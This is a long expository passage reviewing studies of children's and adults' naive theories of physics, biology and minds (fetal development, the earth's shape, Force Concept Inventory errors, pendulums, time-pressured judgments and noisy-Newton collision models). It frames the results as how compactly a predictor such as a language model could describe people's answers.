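Four classes give the shortest description of the children's answers. The largest class, 42% of the children, mostly chose the different shape. Another 30% always chose the smaller copy, and 6% leaned toward the incomplete part, as if a baby grew limbs the way a plant grows branches. The remaining 22% switched between the smaller copy and the different shape without a clear system. Van Schijndel and colleagues credit the other 78% with a mental model. However, a child who chose the right picture each time may simply have known six facts. The researchers think this is unlikely because children seldom see pictures of fetuses. Only the smaller-copy and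 incomplete-part classes, 36% of the children, were coherently wrong.

The four classes shorten the description from 8.2 bits per child to 6.1, so they capture some of the pattern in the answers but miss a good deal of it. Using four classes instead of three saves only 4 bits out of nearly 2,000. *Children's thoughts on unborn babies* (van Es, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report on the same children, analyzed smaller sets of questions, each with two about shape and two about bodily functions. In the set it reports most fully, 95% of the children fell into two large classes, and a different set needed only three classes in total. Children's classes on one set correlated only moderately (0.52 to 0.65) with their classes on another. The exact number of classes is therefore uncertain, although the division between "smaller" and "different" is fairly secure.

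The results for bodily functions were different. Six questions asked how a baby drinks, breathes and keeps warm, early and late in the pregnancy. Two-thirds of the children correctly answered that all of these work differently before birth, and the rest made systematic errors only about breathing. Van Schijndel and colleagues concluded that children have no naive theory of these functions and reason from separate facts. Yet the children agreed with each other so well that their answers are easy to predict and take only 3.3 bits per child to describe, about half as many as the answers about shape. The students with shared triggers in the thirty-question test also agreed well with each other.

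### The shape of the earth

The longest argument over these methods concerns children's ideas about the earth. *Mental models of the earth* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1992) describes interviews with 60 children aged six to 11, who drew the earth and answered open questions about it. *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat* gives the counts. Twenty-three children had the correct, spherical model. Twelve thought that people live on flat ground inside a hollow sphere, eight believed in two earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one underfoot, and four described a sphere with flattened areas where people can stand. Two thought the earth was simply flat, and only 11 fitted no model.

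A hollow sphere, like the synthetic conceptions of day and night, lets a child accept that the earth is round and still believe that the ground is flat. Vosniadou and Brewer traced the wrong models to two assumptions, that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall, combined with whatever adults had told the child. If they were right, most of the errors would follow from a very short description.

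Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki and several colleagues suspected that the method had produced the naive models. Children might draw a flat earth because it is easier (Jarrett, 2005, *What on Earth…?*), and a word like "earth" is ambiguous. In *Children's representations of the earth*, Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee questioned 59 six-year-olds, varying whether the questions were open or multiple-choice and whether the children drew or used 3-D models. *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle* (Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki, 2022), which reviews the dispute from the critics' side, reports that methods like Vosniadou's led to answers that fitted naive models, while the other methods led to fragmented answers.

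Nobes and colleagues also gave the original questions to 44 astronomers at the Paris and Toulouse observatories, 27 professionals and the rest postgraduate and postdoctoral students. Many gave answers that would have counted as naive in a child, and some seemed to contradict themselves. Even when the researchers counted only each astronomer's most scientific answers, fewer than half qualified as having a coherent scientific model. In an earlier study, six- and seven-year-olds did better on a reworded version that asked them to imagine looking at the earth from a spaceship window before describing its shape.

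The astronomers' results show that the original questions can make people look naive when they aren't, but not that children who gave the same answers knew better. A child and an astronomer may draw flat ground for different reasons. The reworded questions are better evidence of what children know, although mentioning a spaceship window may also remind them of photographs taken from space. If so, the wording triggered the children's answers, much as knowledge in pieces would predict.

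The scoring also affected the results. *When Is an Interview an Inter View* describes a study in which Valérie Frède and colleagues interviewed 178 French children aged five to 11. They found much the same models when they scored the drawings and open answers by Vosniadou and Brewer's scheme, but no evidence of naive models when they tested the same answers statistically for coherence. The scoring of the Greek force interviews had raised a similar doubt.

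In *Children's knowledge of the earth*, Straatemeier, van der Maas and Jansen (2008) designed a paper-and-pencil test in which children choose among pictures. They gave it to samples of 328 and 381 children and ran latent class analyses on the answers, so judges did not have to classify them. The results did not support Vosniadou and Brewer's naive models. Older children's answers were more consistent, as one would expect if children gradually assemble the correct model from fragments.

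Vaiopoulou and Papageorgiou (2018), in *Primary students' conceptions of the Earth*, repeated the test with 184 Greek children aged six to eight. When asked what the earth looks like, 95% chose the correct picture, but only 54% did so for where people live on it and 21% for how night falls. The analysis favored two classes of children, one (61%) that gave mostly scientific answers and one that gave a mixture. A child in the mixed class had a 27% chance of choosing the scientific picture of where people live, a 26% chance of choosing the disk and a 31% chance of choosing the hollow sphere, so knowing that a child is in this class does very little to predict the child's answer.

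The two classes shorten the description by only 24 bits compared with a single class, or 0.13 bits per child. But BIC also penalizes extra classes heavily. Each one in this analysis adds 38 parameters, which lengthen the description by about 143 bits, so a model of the earth that only two or three children held could never have saved enough bits to justify its own class. A model held by a fifth of the children, as the hollow sphere was in 1992, would easily have saved enough, but only four of the 184 children chose the hollow sphere when asked what the earth looks like.

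According to van Schijndel and colleagues, Vosniadou and colleagues had already replied to the critics in 2004 that a multiple-choice test restricts children's answers and lets them recognize a correct picture they couldn't have come up with themselves. The Greek percentages are consistent with this, since nearly every child picked out the globe, a familiar image, but far fewer could put people in the right places on it. *Is the world round or flat* addressed the complaint about restricted options by offering 59 children aged six to eight a full range of answers, and even the youngest preferred the scientific ones. The complaint about recognition is harder to answer, because any list of options that includes the truth gives children a chance to recognize it.

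Vosniadou and colleagues also argued that children build a model on the spot when they have to draw or explain something. If so, a test that requires neither would find no models even in children who can form them. The prenatal study tested this by having some children draw an unborn baby before answering the questions and others afterwards. Drawing first made the children's answers slightly more consistent, mainly by increasing the share of children who were consistently wrong. Those who drew first gave the same kind of answer to 84% of the early-shape questions on average, compared with 79% for the others. The "smaller copy" class made up 37% of those who drew first and 25% of the rest, while the mixed class made up 16% and 24%.

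Open questions had no such effect. When van Schijndel and colleagues interviewed 38 other children, half gave the same kind of answer to all three questions about early shape, compared with 72% for the matching questions on the picture test. The two methods put only 16 of the 36 children with complete data in the same class. Straatemeier and colleagues also did not find that drawing made answers about the earth more consistent. The idea that children form models on the spot therefore has some support, but not enough to explain why drawings and picture tests gave such different results.

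A predictor has to learn that people answer differently when they choose a picture than when they explain something in their own words, but it doesn't have to settle what the children really know. Ordinary text is closer to an open explanation than to a picture test, so a language model may have to predict more hollow-sphere answers than the latent class analyses would suggest, even if the critics are right about the children.

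Researchers have found coherent classes of answers on at least one neighboring topic. *What do children know and understand about universal gravitation* reports a study in which 144 people aged 5 to 18 predicted what would happen to a stone dropped in various places, including the moon, an orbiting spaceship and a falling elevator. Latent class analysis identified three coherent patterns of prediction, each with its own justifications.

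Finding classes doesn't prove that people fall into distinct groups, because a continuous scale can often fit the same data equally well. Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, gave the earth test to 502 Greek children and found three classes, which were just high, middle and low scorers. They compared the answers with two sets of simulated data, one with distinct groups and one with a continuous range of ability. The result was 0.37 on an index where values above 0.5 suggest distinct groups and values below 0.5 suggest a continuum, which slightly favors a continuum. But they had scored each answer by how advanced it was, which can hide the difference between two equally naive models.

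### Wrong answers that go together in physics

Physics teachers have collected answers on a much larger scale. The Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992, has 30 questions with five options each, and most of the wrong options match misconceptions that students had voiced in interviews. One question, similar to McCloskey's curved tube problem, shows a ball leaving a circular channel, and one wrong option is a path that keeps curving.

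In 2016 Eric Brewe, Jesper Bruun and Ian Bearden treated the wrong answers as a network. They linked two answers whenever the same student chose both, gave more weight to links that more students shared, and used an algorithm to find clusters. They studied 143 first-year physics students in Denmark, who averaged 81% on the test. They found nine clusters but could clearly interpret only two, the impetus theory and the idea that more force gives more result.

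In *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019), Wells, Henderson and colleagues tried to repeat this with 4,509 tests that American students took before a mechanics course and 4,716 taken after it. The algorithm put all the wrong answers into a single cluster. They suspected that the sample size was the reason, so they drew 100 random samples of 143 students from their data, and the algorithm still found one cluster at least 92% of the time. Other algorithms split the small samples into several clusters, but these clusters combined largely unrelated questions. Wells and colleagues attribute the Danish result to the small sample and to how Brewe and colleagues removed weak links from the network.

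The underlying problem is that popular answers occur together by chance. Suppose that 1,000 students take a test, and 400 of them choose each of two unrelated wrong answers. About 160 students will choose both. Now take two rare answers that 50 students each choose, with 40 students choosing both. The rare answers are almost inseparable, but a raw count gives them a quarter of the weight of the unrelated pair. Correlation corrects for this by subtracting the overlap that chance would produce:

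r = (B – Npq) / (N √(p(1 – p) q(1 – q)))

Here N is the number of students, B is the number who chose both answers, and p and q are the shares of students who chose each answer. The unrelated pair has a correlation of 0, and the rare pair 0.79.

Wells and colleagues therefore rebuilt the network from correlations. They dropped any answer that fewer than 30 students had chosen and any correlation of 0.2 or less. To reduce the effect of chance in sampling, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the answers that landed in the same group more than 80% of the time. This left nine groups before the course and 11 after it, mostly of two or three answers each. Three were artifacts of questions that share a scenario. On those questions, a student who gets the first wrong and then reasons correctly will get the next wrong too.

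The other groups mostly match known misconceptions. Students who thought the forces in a head-on collision are unequal tended to think the same about a car pushing a truck and about one student pushing another. Students who chose a curved path for the ball leaving the channel also tended to choose one for a ball whose string breaks. These errors carry over between isomorphic problems, which look different but have the same solution in physics, so a predictor can cover several questions with one entry.

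McCloskey's theory implies wider links than that. The curved path, the force that supposedly keeps a kicked puck going and the fading upward force on a tossed ball all follow from impetus, so a student who believes one should tend to believe the others. The puck and the tossed ball did fall into one group, along with a tennis ball after it is hit. In women's answers after the course, this group also included two questions about objects moving in a circle. But the curved path stayed in a separate group.

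Wells and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.15 so that weaker links were included. If the small groups were parts of a larger theory, they should then have merged. The five-answer group about moving objects now appeared for men as well as women, but most of the other new groups mixed unrelated ideas. The researchers concluded that students have "isolated incorrect beliefs strongly tied to the type of question asked".

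This is fairly strong evidence against a single naive theory of motion, though correlations depend on differences between students. If every student held the impetus theory, wrong answers would differ only through slips, and slips in different questions wouldn't correlate. But these students did differ, with men averaging 43% and women 32% before the course. If half of the students had held one coherent theory and the other half hadn't, the wrong answers that theory produces should have formed a large correlated group.

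Even the links that passed the threshold can be weak. If a fifth of students choose each of two wrong answers, a correlation of 0.2 means that a student who chose one has a 36% chance of choosing the other, instead of 20%. Using this link shortens the description of the answers by about 0.03 bits per student. With thousands of students, the total reduction easily exceeds the few bits needed to store the link, so a good predictor would learn it, but it would still leave most of a student's errors unexplained.

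### What test writers decide in advance

The same method gave different results on the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a test of 43 questions with at least six options each. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* analyzed 3,956 tests from before a course and 3,719 from after one. When the analysis included only answers that at least 20% of students had chosen, the groups corresponded to just four misconceptions. With a cutoff of 5% or 10%, there were many large, complicated groups, and they differed considerably between men and women. On the Force Concept Inventory, a cutoff of about 4% had been enough to produce simple groups, which were very similar for men and women.

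Much of this difference probably comes from the tests. By one analysis, a student needs 19 separate principles to solve the Force Concept Inventory but only eight for the longer test, which repeats similar questions. Its first seven questions are all about someone pushing a sled, and all but one of its 43 questions share a scenario with others. A student who applies one idea to seven similar questions in a row will look more coherent than a student who meets seven different situations. The number of error groups a study finds therefore depends partly on how the test was written.

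Test writers also decide which errors students can show. A student whose idea isn't among the options has to pick the nearest one, so students with different reasons can end up in the same group, and a student with an unusual but coherent theory can look inconsistent. Wells and colleagues accept that their analysis can't distinguish naive theories from knowledge in pieces, and suggest that this would require a test designed for the purpose. Guessing habits unrelated to physics can also contribute to the patterns. When Scott and Schumayer analyzed all 150 options on the Force Concept Inventory together, three of the six patterns they found seemed to come partly from students who kept choosing the same letter when they weren't sure.

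Fixed options also make people look easier to describe than they are. A student's choice among five options takes at most 2.3 bits to encode, however confused the thinking behind it. The same student's explanation in a homework assignment or an online forum would take many more, and language models learn from text of that kind.

### Weak links between tests about other minds

The argument that children's understanding of minds is a theory depended on the same error appearing in several tasks related to the false-belief test. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave preschoolers, school-age children and adults a wider range of tests of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. The tests differed in format, difficulty, how much they involved emotion, and whether they asked about mental states directly.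 Scores varied widely on every test, but at every age the scores on different tests barely correlated.

This result makes it unlikely that one theory, right or wrong, guides most of what people say about minds. It is compatible with Gopnik and Wellman's narrower claim, since a three-year-old may well make the same mistake about Maxi's belief and about their own earlier belief. Imprecise measurement could account for part of the result, because unreliable tests of the same ability correlate less than reliable ones. If half the variation in each test's scores were noise, the expected correlation would be at most 0.5, even if both tests measured exactly the same thing.

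A total score also records how many errors a person made but not which ones. Two people can get the same score by making quite different mistakes, or share a misconception but score differently because one of them applies it more often. Predicting what someone will say requires the individual wrong answers, which the correlations between total scores leave out.

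## Experiments that change the wording, the task or the time allowed

A questionnaire asks everyone the same questions in the same form, so it can't show how much the form affects the answers. Experimenters can test this by keeping the physics of a problem fixed and changing its wording, its picture or what people have to do to answer. If a person's answers come from one theory, they should match across these versions, but if they depend on which pieces of knowledge the problem triggers, small changes in form should be enough to alter them.

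People may not group problems as a physicist does, so inconsistent answers to two problems are stronger evidence against a coherent theory when the people answering regard the problems as the same.

### A pendulum and a trapeze

In the 1980s, Michael Ranney asked adults with little physics to predict the path of a pendulum bob after someone cuts the string in mid-swing, and the path of a trapeze artist who lets go. diSessa and colleagues report that only 20% gave matching predictions. Even when people called the two situations "fundamentally similar", only 31% of their drawn paths matched.

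*Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics* (Ranney, 1994) reports similar figures for a wider set of problems. Answers matched 20% of the time between pendulum problems and isomorphic ones about dropped or thrown objects, 19% among isomorphic problems about swinging objects, and 31% for pairs that the person had said were alike. When two pendulum problems were mirror images of each other, people gave answers that were not mirror images 26% of the time.

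The 31% is the hardest of these figures to reconcile with a single theory, because it doesn't depend on how a physicist or McCloskey would group the problems. But Ranney sorted the drawings into many shapes of path, and finer categories produce fewer matches. If people had drawn ten shapes equally often and at random, 10% of pairs would have matched, so 31% may still be well above chance.

Some of the mismatches follow a rule that isn't needed in physics. Resnick (1988), in *Generative Processes in Representations of Problems*, describes related studies at the University of Pittsburgh, where Ranney wrote a dissertation on the subject. In one, 63% of the subjects said that an object dropped by someone walking, or from a moving train, would fall straight down. None of them said this about an object thrown sideways or upward. In 90% of first predictions for the sideways throw, the object traveled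 level for a while before it began to fall. Resnick suggests that people think a thrown object has sideways motion of its own, while a carried object loses its sideways motion on release.

Resnick could reproduce several of the common drawings by assuming that people divide motion into upward, downward and sideways parts, each with a few possible settings. Downward motion may start at once, build up gradually or wait until the sideways motion has run out. If it waits, the path runs level and then turns a sharp corner, as when a cartoon character runs off a cliff. On this analysis, most people were inconsistent by Newton's standards but consistent within their own pattern, apart from some answers that came from particular memories or from the look of the picture. Two or three options for each setting would allow perhaps a few dozen patterns, so identifying a person's pattern would take about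 five bits. Because Resnick worked out the settings after seeing the drawings, they need testing on new problems.

Asking people to be consistent made little difference. In another of the Pittsburgh studies, researchers told one group to review their answers to 16 problems and make them consistent with each other. This group changed three or four answers on average, about as many as people told to revise anything they liked. Presumably they saw few inconsistencies to fix.

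Their answers may also have been quite stable. Ranney describes a master's thesis by Susan Hojnacki, who gave people the same problems again, without warning, nearly a month later. The subjects scored only 1.7 for agreement between their answers to isomorphic problems, where random answers would score about 1.5 and perfectly matched ones 3.0. But when they met the identical problem again, their answers were closer to perfect agreement than to chance. Ranney inferred from this that people have fairly stable personal theories, which researchers haven't yet been able to describe.

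Nancy Cooke and Sarah Breedin disagreed in *Naive misconceptions of Cooke and Breedin's research* (1994), pointing out that people who make up an answer on the spot will also repeat themselves, as long as the problem and their knowledge stay the same. Stable answers over a month therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. A predictor would need a separate table of answers for each person in either case, so the difference hardly matters for prediction.

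### Explanations made up on the spot

Cooke and Breedin were replying to Ranney's criticism of their experiments. In *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly* (1994), they had argued that people base both their predictions and their explanations on whatever the problem brings to mind, and seldom on an impetus theory. In the first experiment, 60 students and aerospace employees answered 12 problems (four scenes in three versions each). Some people drew the moving object's path, others chose among four drawings, and everyone wrote down a reason.

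Two of the scenes were a ball rolling off a cliff and a rocket drifting sideways through space when its engine fires. Both objects follow the same curve, because a steady motion in one direction combines with an accelerating motion at right angles to it. People gave the right answer 72% of the time for the cliff and 31% for the rocket. A defender of the impetus theory can't easily argue that these are different cases under the theory, because both objects are moving actively before the new force takes over.

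The form of the answer also mattered in the second experiment, which had 148 people. Those with little physics drew the rocket's path correctly 25–29% of the time, depending on the version, and chose correctly between two drawings 56–72% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the higher scores don't show that many of them recognized the correct path. Cooke and Breedin also cite a study by Mary Kaiser and colleagues, who found that people made fewer errors on the curved-tube problem when the tube was a coiled garden hose with water running through it.

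Cooke and Breedin looked for naive theories in the written explanations. They counted a person as having one if the person made the same type of error on all three versions of at least two scenes. Only three of the 60 people met this criterion with impetus explanations, while 11 were consistently Newtonian. In the second experiment, nobody consistently gave impetus explanations, and 30 people were consistently Newtonian.

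Ranney agreed with Cooke and Breedin that context has a large effect on people's answers but objected to nearly everything else. They had grouped different ideas together as "impetus", so a person who consistently held one of them might look inconsistent. Some of their problems were also faulty. In two of the three cliff drawings that they scored as correct, the ball ends up falling vertically, which is itself a common mistake. Short written answers also concealed what people thought. When Ranney interviewed 28 people at length, all showed some sign of believing in an internal force and in its fading, although each impetus idea accounted for less than half of their reasoning.

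The objection about written answers is the most serious, and Cooke and Breedin's numbers support it. In the first experiment, 48% of the explanations were vague, incomplete or just a description of the scene. If such answers had occurred at random, a person who thought of impetus every time would have passed the test for a theory only about one time in ten. Of the wrong explanations that revealed a reason, half involved impetus. In the second experiment, 44% of impetus explanations went with a wrong path, compared with about 22% of all other explanations, although Cooke and Breedin concluded that impetus explanations were unrelated to whether people got the path right.

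Cooke and Breedin replied that a broad category should make consistency easier to find, and that interviewers can suggest ideas to the people they interview. To show how easily this happens, they had included a true-false test with statements about impetus taken from the research literature. All but three of the 148 people, including nearly all of those with physics training, gave at least one answer that fitted the impetus theory.

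An earlier experiment gave a more mixed result. DiSessa and colleagues report that Anderson, Tolmie and others (1992) systematically varied features such as mass and speed in McCloskey's problems, and found that people's predictions changed with the context but their explanations were relatively coherent. One possible reason is that the same explanation can fit different predictions. For example, someone may say "the force wears off" whether they draw a path that bends gradually or one that turns a corner.

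The text that language models learn from is more like Cooke and Breedin's written answers than like Ranney's interviews, because no one asks the writer follow-up questions to clarify the meaning.

### Catching a ball and drawing its path

Changing the task can make people look much better at physics. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave the same people three tasks with the same pendulum, a ball swinging on a string. In the first, people moved a bucket to catch the ball after a knife cut the string. In the second, they chose when to cut the string so that the ball would land in a fixed bucket. Both tasks were on a computer screen that hid the ball's fall, so people had to work out where it would go. Afterwards, they drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum.

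Smith and colleagues compared people's responses in the first two tasks with a model that applies Newton's laws to slightly uncertain information, and with four models that make typical mistakes, including one based on impetus. The Newtonian model was the best fit for 24 of the 32 people. On average, people's bucket positions correlated almost perfectly with the model's (0.99), and the model also predicted how they would miss.

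On paper, only seven of the 32 people drew paths roughly consistent with physics, and 6% got all four right. Ten people's drawings fitted none of the patterns known from earlier work, and no single pattern covered more than 22% of people. For eight people, a mistaken model best fitted how they caught and released, but none of them drew the paths that this model predicts. Their wrong drawings therefore didn't come from a wrong theory that they used for every task.

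People also agreed with each other less on paper. The average correlation between one person's errors and other people's was 0.76 for catching, 0.53 for releasing and 0.29 for drawing. Some of this drop may be because each person made only four drawings but did 240 trials of each screen task. The lack of movement on paper probably doesn't explain the drop. In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues showed some people a swinging pendulum before they drew. Their drawings changed because they judged the ball's speed differently, but they didn't use more accurate physics.

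Fischer and Mahon (2022) suggest a reason for the gap between people's answers on paper and their actions. The brain may predict motion mainly to guide a person's own actions, and a diagram seen from outside requires the prediction in the wrong format. A language model has to predict the kind of answer people give on paper, because text records what people say about falling balls and not where they put their hands. Those answers are less accurate and more varied than people's actions.

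### Whether the triggers are regular

Triggers can be encoded compactly only if they work the same way in most people. Biology education has some of the clearest evidence on this, because researchers in that field have varied the surface features of evolution questions.

Nehm and Ha (2011), in *Item feature effects in evolution assessment*, analyzed 1,200 open-ended explanations by undergraduate biology majors. The questions asked how a change had come about, and the researchers kept the organism and the trait comparable while varying the rest. Students used more naive ideas when a species had lost a trait, as cave fish have lost their sight, than when it had gained one. This held for animals and plants, both within and between species. Students also used the main ideas of natural selection less often when explaining a loss. They used more naive ideas to explain differences between species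 than differences within one.

*Exploring the influence of plant and animal item contexts* lists further effects of this kind. In a 2010 study by Nettle, for example, participants expressed more correct ideas about variation and fewer misunderstandings when answering questions about human evolution than when answering questions about other animals.

Nehm and Ha call their effects "predictable", and a predictor could cover each effect with a single entry. But a count of naive ideas doesn't identify them. One student may say that a species lost a trait because it no longer needed it, and another that the trait wasted away through disuse. Students also differ in how strongly a trigger affects them. Opfer, Nehm and Ha (2012), in *Cognitive foundations for science assessment design*, found that superficial features most strongly influenced students who did poorly. To use such a trigger well, a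 predictor would need information about the student as well as the question.

The Pittsburgh result on dropped and thrown objects allows a rough estimate of how many bits a predictor saves by learning a regular trigger. Suppose that half the questions are about carried objects, for which 63% of people answer "straight down", and half are about thrown objects, for which nobody does. To encode whether a given answer is "straight down", a predictor that ignores the difference needs 0.90 bits on average, and one that uses it needs 0.48. If the rule took 100 bits to store, the savings would match that after about 240 answers, which is very few compared with the amount of text used to train a language model.

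The remaining 0.48 bits all come from the carried objects, where people disagree with each other. Ranney's 31% suggests that a good deal of variation lies below this level, in distinctions that people make without noticing and don't share. On this evidence, triggers are regular enough to predict how often people will make an error on a given type of question. They are much less useful for predicting one person's exact answer, as the questions about the ball on a string and the ball in a tube also suggested.

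### Judgments in a hurry

Changing the question can alter which idea comes to mind. Experiments with time pressure show that learning the correct theory doesn't remove the naive one. The best-known are by Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel. Their main study, published in 2012, tested 150 college students on 200 statements, according to Scientific American. An earlier version, *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), tested 65 students and gives results for ten subject areas, from fractions to evolution.

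Students judged each statement true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The naive and scientific theories agree on half the statements ("The moon revolves around the Earth" is true under both) and disagree on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". Averaged over the ten subject areas, students judged 84% of the first type correctly and 63% of the second. They were also slower on the second type in every area, by between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds, though two of these differences were too small to be reliable. The delay remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, so the naive theory seemed to slow students even when they gave the scientific answer.

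Specialists show traces of the same thing. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill found that biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as alive than at classifying animals. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked whether physical scientists in a hurry would accept the purpose-based explanations of nature that they normally reject. Bostonia's *The Natural Design Default* (2013) reports that the 80 scientists came from universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT, and that only some worked under time pressure. Typical statements were that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion and that the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light.

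The hurried scientists accepted more of these statements. So did hurried academics in the humanities, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Both groups accepted fewer than college students, but the scientists did no better than the humanities scholars. Apparently, long education of any kind helps people hold back such explanations, and scientific training adds little.

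Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *Human function compunction*, had tested whether students in a hurry simply make more mistakes of every kind. They included false statements that don't mention a purpose, such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". Hurried students accepted more purpose-based explanations but made no more errors on these other statements.

Other objections are stronger. The ozone layer does protect the earth from ultraviolet light, so a scientist with a few seconds to read may approve the statement because of that fact, without believing that the ozone layer exists for that purpose. The true-false statements are also hard to match for difficulty. "12/13 is greater than 1/13" is easier than "1/13 is greater than 1/30" for reasons that may have little to do with a childhood theory of fractions. The scoring key also counts "Fire is composed of matter" as false, though a careful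 student might object that a flame contains hot gas.

Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, raise another problem with the studies of scientists. Many participants were answering outside their specialty, and a string theorist may think about moss no more often than anyone else. Shtulman and Young therefore tried to change how easily ordinary students could reach the scientific answer. They used 480 statements about life and matter, combining a few phrases such as "has weight" with many subjects, which makes the two types of statement easier to compare.

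In the first experiment, some of the 100 students saw a scientific diagram before each statement, some saw an everyday photograph, and some saw no picture. Students who saw diagrams judged the difficult statements more accurately than those who saw photographs, but no faster. In the second, 138 students took a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. They too became more accurate but no faster. Shtulman and Young conclude that people can learn to favor the scientific answer but can't stop the unscientific one from coming to mind.

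These results don't show that what comes to mind is a theory. A single p-prim or a remembered childhood belief could also slow an answer, and diSessa expects p-prims to survive in trained physicists too. Both camps can accept that naive and scientific ideas coexist. Leiser (2001), in *Scattered naive theories*, gives a reason to expect this. Long-term memory has no process for checking that a person's ideas agree. People can reconcile two ideas only by thinking about them together, and they can hold very little in mind at once, so sets of consistent beliefs are likely to be small.

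### Two answers from one speaker

When the naive and scientific theories coexist in one person, predicting that person's answers takes more bits. If everyone held only one of the two theories, at most one bit would identify which, and that would determine all of a person's answers apart from slips. A person who holds both may answer each question from either theory, so predicting the answers requires encoding a choice each time.

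The student data give an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the answers. Students were correct on 63% of the statements where the theories disagree. Without any other information, each answer takes 0.95 bits, so 30 answers take about 29. If 63% of students had always used the scientific theory and the rest had always used the naive one, a student's 30 answers together would take only 0.95 bits. Real students are somewhere in between, because some know more science than others. In mechanics, though, students were right on exactly half of the disputed statements, so their answers are as hard to predict as coin tosses without information about the student or the setting.

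Knowing the setting helps the predictor, because a diagram or a deadline changes how likely each answer is. Whether someone is taking an exam or making a casual remark presumably matters too. But the predictor still has to store both the correct and the mistaken answer, even for a writer who has learned the correct theory.

How often this matters in text is uncertain. Most writers have more than a few seconds to think, and scientists who take their time mostly reject the statements that their hurried colleagues accept. Edited prose should therefore contain fewer of these lapses than chat messages or transcripts of speech. In all three, knowing that the writer is a physicist makes the scientific answer more likely but doesn't rule out the naive one.

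## Computer models that generate human errors

Naive theories and p-prims are both meant to explain wrong answers by untaught ideas, but people may make some errors without any such idea. Someone who understands the world roughly correctly will still make mistakes if they see a situation imprecisely or can't work out everything that will happen in it. If many errors arise this way, the correct theory plus a few numbers for the imprecision would describe them. Researchers have tested this by writing programs that make the same mistakes as people. A program has to answer every question, so its author can't leave gaps for the reader's common sense to fill.

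### Which block is heavier?

In *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013) built a model they call "noisy Newton" of how people judge relative mass. Viewers watch two blocks slide along a line on a screen, collide and move apart, then say which is heavier.

The model starts from the correct physics. Let ua and ub be the velocities of blocks a and b before the collision, va and vb their velocities afterwards, and ma and mb their masses. Because a collision conserves momentum,

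ma / mb = (ub – vb) / (va – ua)

So block a is heavier exactly when va + vb is greater than ua + ub. A viewer who saw all four velocities perfectly and used this rule would never be wrong, however bouncy the blocks were, because the rule doesn't include the bounciness, e. The value of e runs from 0 for objects that stick together to 1 for objects that lose no energy.

In 1982 James Todd and William Warren found that people judge less accurately when the blocks bounce less. When one block starts at rest, people also tend to think the moving block is heavier, an error known as the motor object bias. Many psychologists concluded that people rely on rules of thumb, such as "the block that moves faster afterwards is lighter" and "a block that bounces back is lighter".

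Sanborn and colleagues kept Newton's rule and assumed that viewers see the velocities imprecisely. Suppose block a, with a mass of 4, slides at 6 cm per second into a stationary block b, with a mass of 5, and the coefficient of restitution, e, is 0.5. The blocks move off at 1 and 4 cm per second. Block b is heavier, which a viewer can infer because the final velocities add up to less than the initial ones (5 versus 6). Now suppose the viewer sees the 6 as 5.4 and the 4 as 4.5. The final velocities then seem to add up to more than the initial ones (5.5 versus 5.4), so a viewer who applies Newton's rule correctly concludes that a is heavier. With roughly the amount of noise in their model, this viewer would choose the wrong block about 30% of the time.

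Noise also explains why bounciness matters. The two sums differ by

(1 + e) × (ua – ub) × (mb – ma) / (ma + mb)

In the example, the difference is 1.33 for perfectly bouncy blocks and 0.67 for blocks that stick together. The same noise hides a small difference more often than a large one.

The bias toward the moving block comes from the viewer's expectations. With noise alone, a viewer would choose each of two equal blocks half the time. Someone with imprecise eyesight judges better by combining what they see with what usually happens, and models of vision commonly assume that people expect slow movement more than fast. The noisy Newton model combines observation and expectation using Bayes' rule, which weights each possible explanation by how likely it was beforehand and how well it fits what the viewer saw.

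An expectation of slow movement pulls the viewer's estimates of both sums toward zero, but it affects the initial sum more. Final velocities depend on the initial velocities, the masses and the bounciness, so the viewer expects them to vary more and finds a large final sum less surprising. Under the model's assumptions, the expected spread (standard deviation) is about 2.8 for the initial sum and 3.8 for the final one. If two equal blocks have initial and final sums of 6, a simplified calculation that treats the sums separately gives estimates of about 4.8 and 5.3, so the moving block seems heavier. For the blocks with masses of 4 and 5, the error rate rises from about 30% to about 40%.

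People show a stronger bias than this simplified calculation gives. When Sanborn and colleagues repeated Todd and Warren's second experiment with e at 0.5, people were equally likely to choose either block as the heavier when the moving one had only 59% of the other's mass. With e at 0.1, the figure was 27%.

Sanborn and colleagues compared their noisy Newton model with the two rules of thumb and with a model in which people see the velocities exactly. Their results, converted to bits, show that people's answers in the two experiments take about 2,450 bits to describe with noisy Newton, 2,850 with the rules of thumb and 3,550 with exact vision. Noisy Newton and the rules of thumb each have three adjustable parameters, so noisy Newton's 400-bit shorter description doesn't come from having more parameters.

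The noisy Newton model also explains why hiding the blocks' movement before the collision makes the bias stronger. In the model, a viewer who can't see the initial speeds relies more on the expectation that they were slow. A simpler account, in which the fast block just catches people's attention, wrongly predicts that hiding the movement would remove the bias.

People needn't know Newton's laws to make these judgments. Sanborn and colleagues simulated a viewer who remembers 50 imprecisely seen collisions and judges new ones by comparing them with those memories. The simulated viewer gave much the same answers as the full model. Newton's laws shorten the description of people's judgments even if nobody uses the laws to make them.

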